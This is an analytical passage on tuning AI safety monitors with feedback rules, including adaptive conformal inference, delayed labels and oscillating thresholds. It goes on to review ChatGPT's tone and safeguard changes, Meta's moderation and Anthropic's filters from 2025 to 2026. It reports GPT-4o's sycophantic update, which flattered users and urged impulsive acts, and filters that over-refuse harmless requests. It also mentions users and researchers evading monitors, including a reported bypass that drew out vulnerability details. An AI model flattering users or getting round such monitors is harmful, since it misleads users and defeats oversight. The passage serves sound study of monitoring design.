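where α is the target error rate, α(t) is the error rate the method currently plans for, and err(t) is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower α(t) gives a wider range. With a target of 10 percent and γ = 0.005, the step size they used, each error lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. In a monitor, an error could be a violation that gets through, and a lower α(t) would mean a stricter threshold.

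The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α(t) falls below zero, the method includes every possible outcome and cannot make an error, so α(t) rises again. If α(t) exceeds one, the method includes nothing and always makes an error, so α(t) falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α(t) is its starting value plus a running sum of past deviations from the target, those deviations must nearly cancel, and after T cases

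|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

If α(t) starts at the target, the right-hand side is 181/T for the settings above. The average is therefore certain to be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases, but within one point only after 18,100.

In practice the method can do much better than that. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices and measured its error rate over two-year windows. For Fannie Mae, the error rate stayed near 10 percent through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a constant α(t) failed.

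### What the average leaves out

Raising γ tightens the bound, so a designer who looked only at the bound would choose an extremely volatile rule. With a 10 percent target and a very large γ, the method includes everything in about nine out of ten cases and nothing in the rest. A monitor run this way would meet its target while blocking everything most of the time and then briefly letting everything through.

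Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make the method swing between sets that are too small and sets that are too large. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with any fixed step size, the method returns empty or all-inclusive sets infinitely often. It recommends steps that shrink over time, though small steps would also slow the response to a new kind of attack. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) discusses the stricter requirement that the error rate be right among the cases that used each threshold. Under this requirement, a rule could not meet its target by alternating between a threshold that is too strict and one that is too loose.

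A steady error rate can also hide a system that is getting worse. In a test with ten-option questions, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) found that after the questions shifted to computer science, a system with an adaptive threshold left out the right answer 10.2 percent of the time, close to its 10 percent target, but listed 8.5 of the ten options on average. With a fixed threshold, the system listed 7.7 options and left out the right answer 23.6 percent of the time, so the problem was visible in the error rate. A team with an adaptive threshold therefore has to watch the threshold as well as the error rate.

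Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, calculates how much larger prediction sets must be to keep the running error rate within a limit after every case. With a 10 percent limit, each of the first nine predictions must include every possible answer, because even one error would exceed the limit. After that, the total extra set size grows slowly. If the method has to keep the expected extra size low at every point in the run, the total grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases make it only ten times as large.

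Liu's result assumes that the data are stable and that each case is labeled before the next prediction. If labels arrive late, a monitor would have to treat every pending case as a possible error. An error budget of this kind also doesn't prevent bursts of errors. A system with 50 errors in its first 1,000 cases could then make more than 50 in a row without exceeding a 10 percent limit.

### The PID version

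*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) showed that adaptive conformal inference is purely integral control, like the weekly threshold rule and the standard Lagrange multiplier. The paper's own version has three parts. The first moves the score threshold directly, which avoids the infinite ranges that adaptive conformal inference sometimes gives. The paper calls this part proportional control, although its proof shows that it too is a running sum of errors. The second is an integral term that can respond weakly to a small accumulated error and very strongly as that error nears a limit. The third, which takes the place of a derivative term, is a second model that forecasts the next score.

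One test used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with ranges meant to contain the true number 80 percent of the time. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official forecast's range missed the true number eight times and the PID version's range missed it three times. The PID version did better because its second model was trained on forecasting errors from other states, where the wave came at about the same time.

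Forecasting a safeguard monitor's scores is harder than forecasting deaths, because users change their behavior when the alarm threshold moves, and a model would have to predict that response too. The number of deaths does not depend on the range a forecaster publishes.

### A weekly reset when users change

The team described earlier aims for 20 violations per thousand conversations and resets its threshold every Monday, using reviews that take two weeks. It lowers the threshold by 0.2 points for each violation per thousand above that target. At first, each point of reduction removes two violations per thousand, so the gain is 0.4, below the stability limit of 0.618 for this lag.

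Then users discover a phrasing that makes many harmful conversations score just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold by one point now catches twice as many of these conversations as before. This removes four violations per thousand, so the gain is 0.8.

The table gives the violation rate per thousand, starting from 30 in each case. The cap lets the threshold move at most one point a week. With the dead band, the team ignores any report within 3 of the target.

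| Week | Gain 0.4 | Gain 0.8 | 0.4 with cap | 0.8 with cap | 0.4 with dead band | 0.8 with dead band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 12.4 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
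| 6 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 22.0 |
| 7 | 17.4 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 19.4 | 41.5 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 40.6 |
| 9 | 21.2 | 41.2 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 20.9 | 30.0 |

With a gain of 0.4, the rate overshoots the target once, by about 5, and stays within 1 of it from week 18. With a gain of 0.8, it swings between 4.4 and 41.5 and would hit zero in week 12. Yet its average over weeks 1 to 10 is 22.2, which looks close to the target.

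At the lower gain, the cap roughly halves the first overshoot, but the rate takes until week 5 to come down to the target. At the higher gain, the cap turns the growing swings into a permanent ten-week cycle between 12.4 and 27.6. The average over each cycle is exactly 20, so this rule would satisfy a guarantee about the long-run average even though the rate never settles. A cap of half a point would shrink the swings to 3.6 either side of the target, but under the original response the team would then need ten weeks to bring the rate down from 30 to 20.

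The dead band stops the small swings at the lower gain, where the threshold stops moving in week 9 and the rate stays at 20.9. It makes little difference at the higher gain, because the swings there are much larger than the band.

Even with both the cap and the dead band, the rate keeps swinging 6 above and below the target. To end the cycle, the dead band must be wider than the distance the rate can travel before a report shows the change, which here is three moves of 4 violations per thousand, or 12. If the team ignored errors of up to 7 in either direction, a band 14 wide, the rate would stop at 18 in week 3, but the team would also accept a rate of 27 indefinitely. These figures leave out sampling noise, which would often push a reported rate outside the narrower dead band.

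### Labels that arrive late

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied the conformal rule with outcomes that arrive τ steps late. Their version is

α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

The rule corrects the setting that produced the error instead of the latest setting. It therefore splits into τ separate, alternating sequences with no delay within each one, but the bound is about τ times as large. With the earlier parameters and a delay of 20 steps, getting within one percentage point of the target takes about 362,000 cases instead of 18,100.

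In the weekly example, three sequences would run in rotation. Because they all start from the same setting, this has the same effect as resetting the threshold every third week, once the result of the last move is known. With a gain of 0.8, the rate drops to 22 in week 1 and 20.4 in week 4, and never overshoots. With a gain of 0.4, it is still at 21.3 in week 10. Waiting handles the doubled response much better than the cap or the dead band does, and a team can wait without knowing the gain. Noisy reports would make the three sequences diverge, so resetting a single threshold every third week would be more practical.

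How much a delay matters also depends on how long old information stays relevant. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which forecasting errors stay correlated. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, errors 20 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.36. If the correlation is 0.6, almost none is left after 20 steps. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only their size was, or when conditions switched between states. They did not test it on a safeguard, where the equivalent question is whether an attack is still popular by the time reviewers have labeled it.

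Another version corrects the latest setting whenever a label arrives, as the weekly team does. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, Wang and Simeone (2026) prove a bound for this version to which the delay adds only (longest delay + 1)/T, where T is the number of cases. A delay of 20 rounds adds about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 cases. This small addition does not rule out oscillation, because the bound again covers only the average, which was exactly right even in the permanent cycle above.

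### Labels that never arrive

Wang and Simeone mainly study what happens when a team can track only a few pending cases. In a question-answering test, labels took 30 rounds on average to arrive. The loss measured how far the best listed answer was from a correct one, and the target was 0.3. When a method that tracked only the newest cases could track four or fewer, it dropped nearly every case before the label came, so it got almost no labels and its loss stayed close to 1, the maximum. It needed room for at least 16 cases to approach the target.

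Their own method picks cases at random, keeps them, and gives extra weight to the labels it receives to make up for the missing ones. It moved toward the target even with room for only one case, and faster with room for more. Tracking only the newest cases also failed in a test on finding tumours in medical images, with a mean delay of 32 rounds, when there was room for just one or two cases. The delays in both tests were simulated, but a review team that always starts with the newest reports and lets old ones expire would make the same mistake.

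In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model safeguard with very few labels. For each prompt, the system either listed possible categories, drawn from one safe and 13 risky ones, or asked for the correct label. It received no feedback on whether its decisions were right. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and the underlying classifier had been trained only on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent on ordinary prompts and 59.1 percent on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards.

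The system asked for labels on about 5 percent of prompts. With one setting, its list of categories included the right one for 72.1 percent of the rewritten prompts, counting each label request as a failure. The lists had three categories on average. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced slightly shorter lists at a similar success rate. The guarantee assumes that the system's decisions do not affect later prompts, so it would not cover attackers who learn from what gets through.

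Some changes can be detected without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the latest scores from four safety classifiers with their scores on earlier, harmless traffic. The test detected 86.8 percent of simulated changes. When it used the latest 100 scores, it detected them about 40 prompts after they began, on average. But most of the new prompts were harmful, which made the change much more obvious than a gradual loss of accuracy would be. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless the test had been calibrated on such traffic. This kind of alarm also doesn't measure how many violations get through, so a team can't use it to decide how far to move the threshold.

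### Samples that the threshold selects

Many teams would review the conversations that the monitor flags, so the threshold determines which violations reviewers can find. For example, if 200 of 10,000 conversations break the rules, reviewers can find only those of the 200 that the monitor flags.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 300 | 1,000 |
| Violations among them | 120 | 180 |
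| Share of flags that are violations | 40% | 18% |
| Violations missed | 80 | 20 |

Under the strict threshold, reviewers find 50 percent more violations, although users behave exactly as before. A rule that responds to this count tightens the threshold again, whereas one that responds to the share of correct flags loosens it. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe the tightening loop in systems that govern AI agents, where stricter thresholds lead to more blocks, which lead to more recorded anomalies and then to still stricter thresholds.

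Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations as well would break the loop, but the resulting estimate of missed violations can be very noisy. With the loose threshold, a 1 percent sample contains 97 unflagged conversations and, on average, 0.8 violations. Each violation found counts as 100, so the estimate would usually be 0, 100 or 200 when the true number is 80.

User ratings have a similar gap, because users can't rate an answer that a language model withholds. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) develops a rule that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to learn when a model should answer and when it should say that it doesn't know. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, it would have given the same answer under any threshold up to 0.8, so one rating is informative about all those thresholds. To find out whether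 it has become too cautious, the rule has to keep trying lower thresholds and collecting ratings on answers it would otherwise withhold. The paper's guarantee allows for users who react to earlier decisions, which makes it more relevant to deliberate misuse.

### Rare events and a fixed stop

Severe violations may be too rare to guide changes to the threshold. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a severe violation and reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a week, they will find one about every two years. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need to read about 300,000 conversations without finding any, which would take nearly six years.

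With a target rate of one in 100,000 and γ = 0.005, a single severe miss pushes the adaptive conformal rule's α(t) so far below zero that the monitor would have to block everything for about the next 100,000 conversations. A much smaller γ avoids this but makes the rule far slower to respond. For severe events, a more sensible rule is to stop the system after one confirmed case and investigate.

An automatic stop can also respond to accumulated evidence. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) use a running record of the harm an agent has done to calibrate when to stop it, because a harmless-looking step, such as reading a private file, can become a leak when a later step sends the data out. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the adaptive rule itself as a warning in control systems. If repeated violations push α(t) below 1/(n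 + 1), where n is the number of stored scores, the safety estimate can no longer be trusted. Such tests depend on the monitor detecting the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Marín and Chaudhary's proposal, published in April 2026, is a controller that can never loosen its restrictions on an agent. At each step it may keep the current restrictions, tighten them or, as a last resort, shut the agent down. They prove that the controller always has an allowed action, but this follows directly from the fact that shutting down is always allowed. They have not yet tested how often the controller would have to shut the agent down.

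Forbidding automatic loosening is meant to stop an attacker from behaving well until the controller loosens the threshold, then attacking. It also prevents oscillation but makes any overshoot permanent. In the weekly example, a tighten-only rule would leave the violation rate at 14.8 per thousand with a gain of 0.4 and at 4.4 with a gain of 0.8, with correspondingly more false refusals. Noise would make this worse, because each report that is too high by chance would tighten the threshold and no later report could loosen it. Someone outside the loop would need the authority to reset the threshold.

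## ChatGPT's tone and restrictions, 2025 to 2026

The feedback rules described so far use a formula to change a number. OpenAI has instead used judgment to adjust ChatGPT's tone and caution, usually with a new version of the model. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has become flattering, then cold, then warmer, then more guarded, then looser in some respects. These changes look like oscillation around a target, an interpretation that the published measurements only partly support.

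### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores replies by combining reward signals such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and uncritical agreement). The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

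The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Signal | When OpenAI had it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Before launch | Generally good |
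| Impressions of expert testers | Before launch | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small group of users | Before launch | Users liked the model |
| Feedback after launch | Within three days | Too flattering |
| Test for sycophancy | Not until after the rollback | None at launch |

Delay was therefore not the main problem. OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts before launch but overruled them because the user trial had gone well. The ratings sometimes favored agreeable replies, and with that bias, faster ratings would only have led to the same mistake sooner.

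OpenAI's target was its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the spec. But no test before launch measured how far the model was from it.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

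Restoring an old version of a model is a safe correction that cannot overshoot, because the result is known in advance. But OpenAI's rollback only returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of flattery. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company retired it ten months later.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

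GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a larger correction. In OpenAI's targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér*. In early real use, the share fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back within days of users' protests. It also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", Dataconomy reported.

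A warm reply can still disagree with the user, so making GPT-5 warmer did not have to make it more sycophantic. The published tests cannot show whether it did, because OpenAI's later comparisons start from the version of 15 August, about a week after the launch, and that version may already have had the warmer tone.

### Tighter rules for conversations about distress

The next correction concerned users who were in distress or becoming dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, but acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed and needed strengthening in long conversations. The company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit involving a US teenager. It denied responsibility but promised better responses to warning signs, according to Digital Watch's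 *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

OpenAI started sending sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October, seven weeks after the August version, it also updated the default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The new model was meant to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help.

On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. In a post quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

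The announcement came 11 days after the October update and 13 days before OpenAI published measurements of the update's effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in real use, responses that fell short of the company's guidelines had become 65 percent less common in difficult mental-health conversations and about 80 percent less common in conversations suggesting emotional reliance. It gave no matching figure for the update's drawbacks, such as how often the model treated an ordinary conversation as a crisis.

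OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, on 12 November, and it was more conversational. The table, based on OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), shows the percentage of replies in deliberately difficult tests that complied with OpenAI's rules. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
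|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Sexual content | 78.2 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Harassment | 68.3 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3 | 85.0 | 97.6 |

With GPT-5.1, failures on the mental-health test doubled from October to November, and failures on the emotional-reliance test roughly quadrupled. These increases reversed only about 9 percent of October's gain on mental health and 14 percent of the gain on emotional reliance. In a small trial with real users, responses appeared slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both results was low.

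### Changes of tone in 2026

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, moved two restrictions in opposite directions. According to *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025), it scored higher than GPT-5.1 on safety tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but refused fewer requests for mature content, though apparently not from users known to be under age. On 19 December, OpenAI added settings for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis.

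A run of smaller changes followed. The table is based on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Date (2026) | Change | Trigger given |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 more conversational | None |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 more measured and grounded | None |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 with fewer caveats and dead ends | User feedback |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 with fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" | None |
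| 28 May | GPT-5.5 more natural, with fewer overlong or bulleted replies | None |

OpenAI did not state what triggered the change on 10 February, so its response time cannot be calculated. The change came 19 days after ChatGPT had become more conversational, and it may have been a reaction to that or part of ordinary tuning. Altman called it "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

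Three days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with two weeks' notice. By then, several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions had centred on the model. It had been in ChatGPT for 21 months, including six after OpenAI's failed attempt to retire it.

GPT-5.3 had mixed results. The comparison below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), gives the percentage of each model's replies that complied with the rules in long conversations with simulated users.

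| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 83.2 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5 | 95.2 | 99.2 |

GPT-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm and worse than both earlier models on sexual content. But trials with real users showed no rise in undesirable responses about self-harm, and OpenAI planned to investigate the discrepancy. The tests used the latest version of GPT-5.2, so they cannot separate the effects of the January and February changes.

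Complaints about flattery continued. In June, Eastwood (2026) criticised AI's servile manner in *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*. In September, some users said ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but a journalist's five informal tests suggested otherwise, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*.

GPT-6 reached ordinary chats on 7 October, with a new mix of text, pictures and interactive elements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no separate change of tone from late September to the end of October. OpenAI's safety report for the new models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on mental health and on users under 18, two topics OpenAI began to treat separately only in late 2025.

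### One swing or several decisions?

An oscillation, in the sense used for the weekly threshold, requires the same quantity to pass its target in both directions, with each reversal responding to an outdated measurement. In this record, the changes in tone come closest to meeting that definition. GPT-4o was too flattering, GPT-5 seemed too cold, and OpenAI then made it warmer. But the flattering update came from new reward signals and was not a correction for earlier coldness.

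Emoji use is the smallest and clearest example. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o was using more emojis. In March, early testers found that an updated version used slightly fewer, and in December users got a setting for emoji use.

ChatGPT's handling of distress became much stricter in October 2025 and stayed close to that level through the changes of tone that followed. OpenAI also kept adding to its written rules, with a Model Spec section discouraging emotional reliance in October 2025, principles for teenagers in December, and further guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. Meanwhile, ChatGPT refused fewer requests for mature content. The record is probably best understood as at least three sets of decisions, about tone, dependence and refusals, which sometimes affected one another.

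The best evidence for a link is GPT-5.1, which was more conversational and did somewhat worse on emotional reliance. But GPT-5.3, which used fewer caveats, did better on emotional reliance and worse on self-harm. If a single setting controlled all these behaviors, they should have moved together more consistently.

Alternating complaints are weak evidence of oscillation. People want different things from a chatbot, so an intermediate default would seem too warm to some and too cold to others even if it never changed. A company that always responds to whichever group complains most will move the default back and forth, and each group will have more to complain about when the default has just moved away from its preference. OpenAI wrote after the April incident that one default could not suit everyone. Warmth settings reduce the problem by letting users choose different levels.

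To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same conversations on every version and score flattery, emotional reliance and unnecessary refusals separately. Almost all the figures above come from OpenAI, and TechRadar's five tests are too few to check them. OpenAI's tests have also changed, so scores from different reports are not directly comparable. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7 percent on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 68.8 percent in the report on GPT-5.1 sixteen days later. That gap, for the same model, is more than four times the drop from the October version to GPT-5.1.

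Knowing which measurement led to each decision would also help, as would keeping a random group of users on one version for several months. If their complaints still alternated, changes in tone could not be the cause. ChatGPT users had access to both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for six months, but they chose which to use, so people already attached to GPT-4o were probably more likely to stay with it.

### Ratings in days, harm in months

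A user can rate a reply within seconds, but dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, and the user may enjoy every conversation along the way. A reply that flatters someone or confirms a false belief can therefore raise ratings now and increase harm later. A company that trains on ratings and corrects for harm when the evidence arrives first pushes the model toward such replies and later pushes it away from them.

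Suppose that ratings make a model one point more agreeable every month. Harm becomes visible six months late, and the company then removes 0.2 points for every point of agreeableness the model had when the harm began:

a(t+1) = a(t) + 1 − 0.2 a(t−6).

The two pressures balance at 5 points. If the company saw the harm immediately, a model starting at zero would approach 5 smoothly. With the delay, it reaches 9 after 11 months and falls to about 2 after 25. A weaker response to harm would be a poor remedy, because the company would have to remove less than about 0.057 points per point to avoid overshooting, and the model would then settle above 17. Halving the influence of ratings would halve both the peak and the final level, which is a reason to take seriously OpenAI's promise to rely less on short-term feedback.

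A full cycle in this example takes more than two years. The record from April 2025 to October 2026 covers only 18 months, which is too short to show whether ChatGPT is in a slow cycle of this kind.

Slow signals are also noisier, because the conversations that matter are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April, that would be 750,000 people, but a trial that gave each of two versions to 100,000 users would include only about 150 of them per version. Suppose the old version responds badly to 10 percent of these people and the new one to 15 percent. The expected numbers of people who get bad responses are 15 and about 22, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 6, so the trial could easily miss the increase. By contrast,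 if 10,000 users compare two replies and 52 percent prefer the new one, the result is four standard errors from an even split.

Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. More data would reduce random error but would not resolve disagreement about what makes a reply good.

Frequent updates make slow harm harder to trace. OpenAI changed the tone of its default chat models five times between 22 January and 28 May 2026, never more than 11 weeks apart. A person who became dependent on ChatGPT over six months would have talked to several versions, and it would be hard to tell which one caused the dependence.

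The changes themselves can also hurt people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed the companion's personality. This resembles hysteresis, because users who become attached to a warmer model do not return to where they started when a later update makes it colder.

Fast and slow signals do not always conflict. OpenAI tested short safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise a risk building up over time, and reported that users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A rule based on ratings alone would have given no reason to add the summaries or to reject them.

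Some fast signals also measure possible harm more directly than ratings do. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after its release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, so the monitoring had caught an unintended change.

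## Misuse and moderation filters loosened and tightened after release

Companies that filter forbidden posts or dangerous requests hear about some problems much sooner than others, as with ChatGPT's tone. Someone whose harmless post disappears can complain at once, but nobody may ever notice a harmful one that got through. Meta and Anthropic have both changed such filters since 2025, mostly by loosening them.

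### Meta removes fewer posts

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a return to the company's "roots around free expression" in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, published on 7 January 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company raised the thresholds at which its automated systems remove a post, added layers of review in some cases, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. For less harmful violations, Meta now waits for a user to report the post. SMEX, a digital rights group, considers user reports generally less reliable than automated enforcement.

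Meta's removals fell by as much as 50 percent, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025.

Mistaken removals also fell. The table uses the first-quarter report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third-quarter summary in Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

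| Period | Months from the change to the end of the period | Mistaken removals |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 3 | Down by half in the US |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 6 | Down by more than 75% in the US |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 9 | Down by more than 90% worldwide; just under 10% of Facebook removals and 13% of Instagram removals were wrong |
| First half of 2026 | 18 | About 9% of Facebook removals and 8% of Instagram removals were wrong |

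Even in the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed at least 36.5 million posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

The public learned of these results even later, when Meta published its second-quarter figures on 27 August and its third-quarter figures on 11 December, about eight and eleven months after the change. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would report only twice a year from 2026. Meta itself can react sooner because it tracks mistakes weekly.

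The drop in mistakes could reflect less enforcement, as Social Media Today noted, rather than a more accurate filter. If Meta removed half as many posts and the same share of removals were wrong, mistakes would fall by half, which matches the first-quarter result. The later results, a 90 percent drop in mistakes with 10 percent of removals still wrong, are harder to explain by less enforcement. If removals had fallen only by half, then half of all removals must have been wrong before the change. It seems more likely that removals kept falling after March or that the figures count different things.

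The share of correct removals also leaves out the harmful posts that Meta missed. To account for those, Meta has reviewers label a sample and estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in the first quarter, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported increases in violent content and bullying and harassment on Facebook.

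In the third quarter, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, according to a passage quoted by The Post Millennial. That may be right, but it means Meta changed its measuring method while people were trying to judge the effect of the new thresholds. Meta could have separated the two effects by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and the new procedure.

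Meta does not appear to have tightened its filters again by mid-2026. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the prevalence of rule-breaking posts as consistent, so Meta had little reason to tighten the filters based on its own figures. The next figures may be harder to compare, because the report also describes using newer AI systems both to enforce Meta's rules and to help measure prevalence. If both systems overlook the same kinds of post, prevalence will look low even as those posts spread.

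Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* tracks appeals and restored posts for each type of violation, but appeals can only reveal posts that Meta should have left up, not violations it missed. Appeals also tend to fall when Meta removes fewer posts, even if its decisions haven't improved.

### Anthropic's filters for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's filters are small AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to a larger model and the model's replies. An early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly blocked 1.50 percent of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05 percent of a harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while resisting attacks equally well, so the researchers thought better classifiers could solve much of the problem.

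On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to selected organisations. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false refusal usually means a weaker answer. Anthropic reported at launch that this switch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the biology filter blocked almost every request in its field.

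Anthropic deliberately set the filters to also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch.

| Date (2026) | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Filters act in under 5% of sessions |
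| 30 June | Stricter cybersecurity filter | Stops a reported bypass over 99% of the time; blocks more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

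The June tightening followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension was a very large correction for a small error, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

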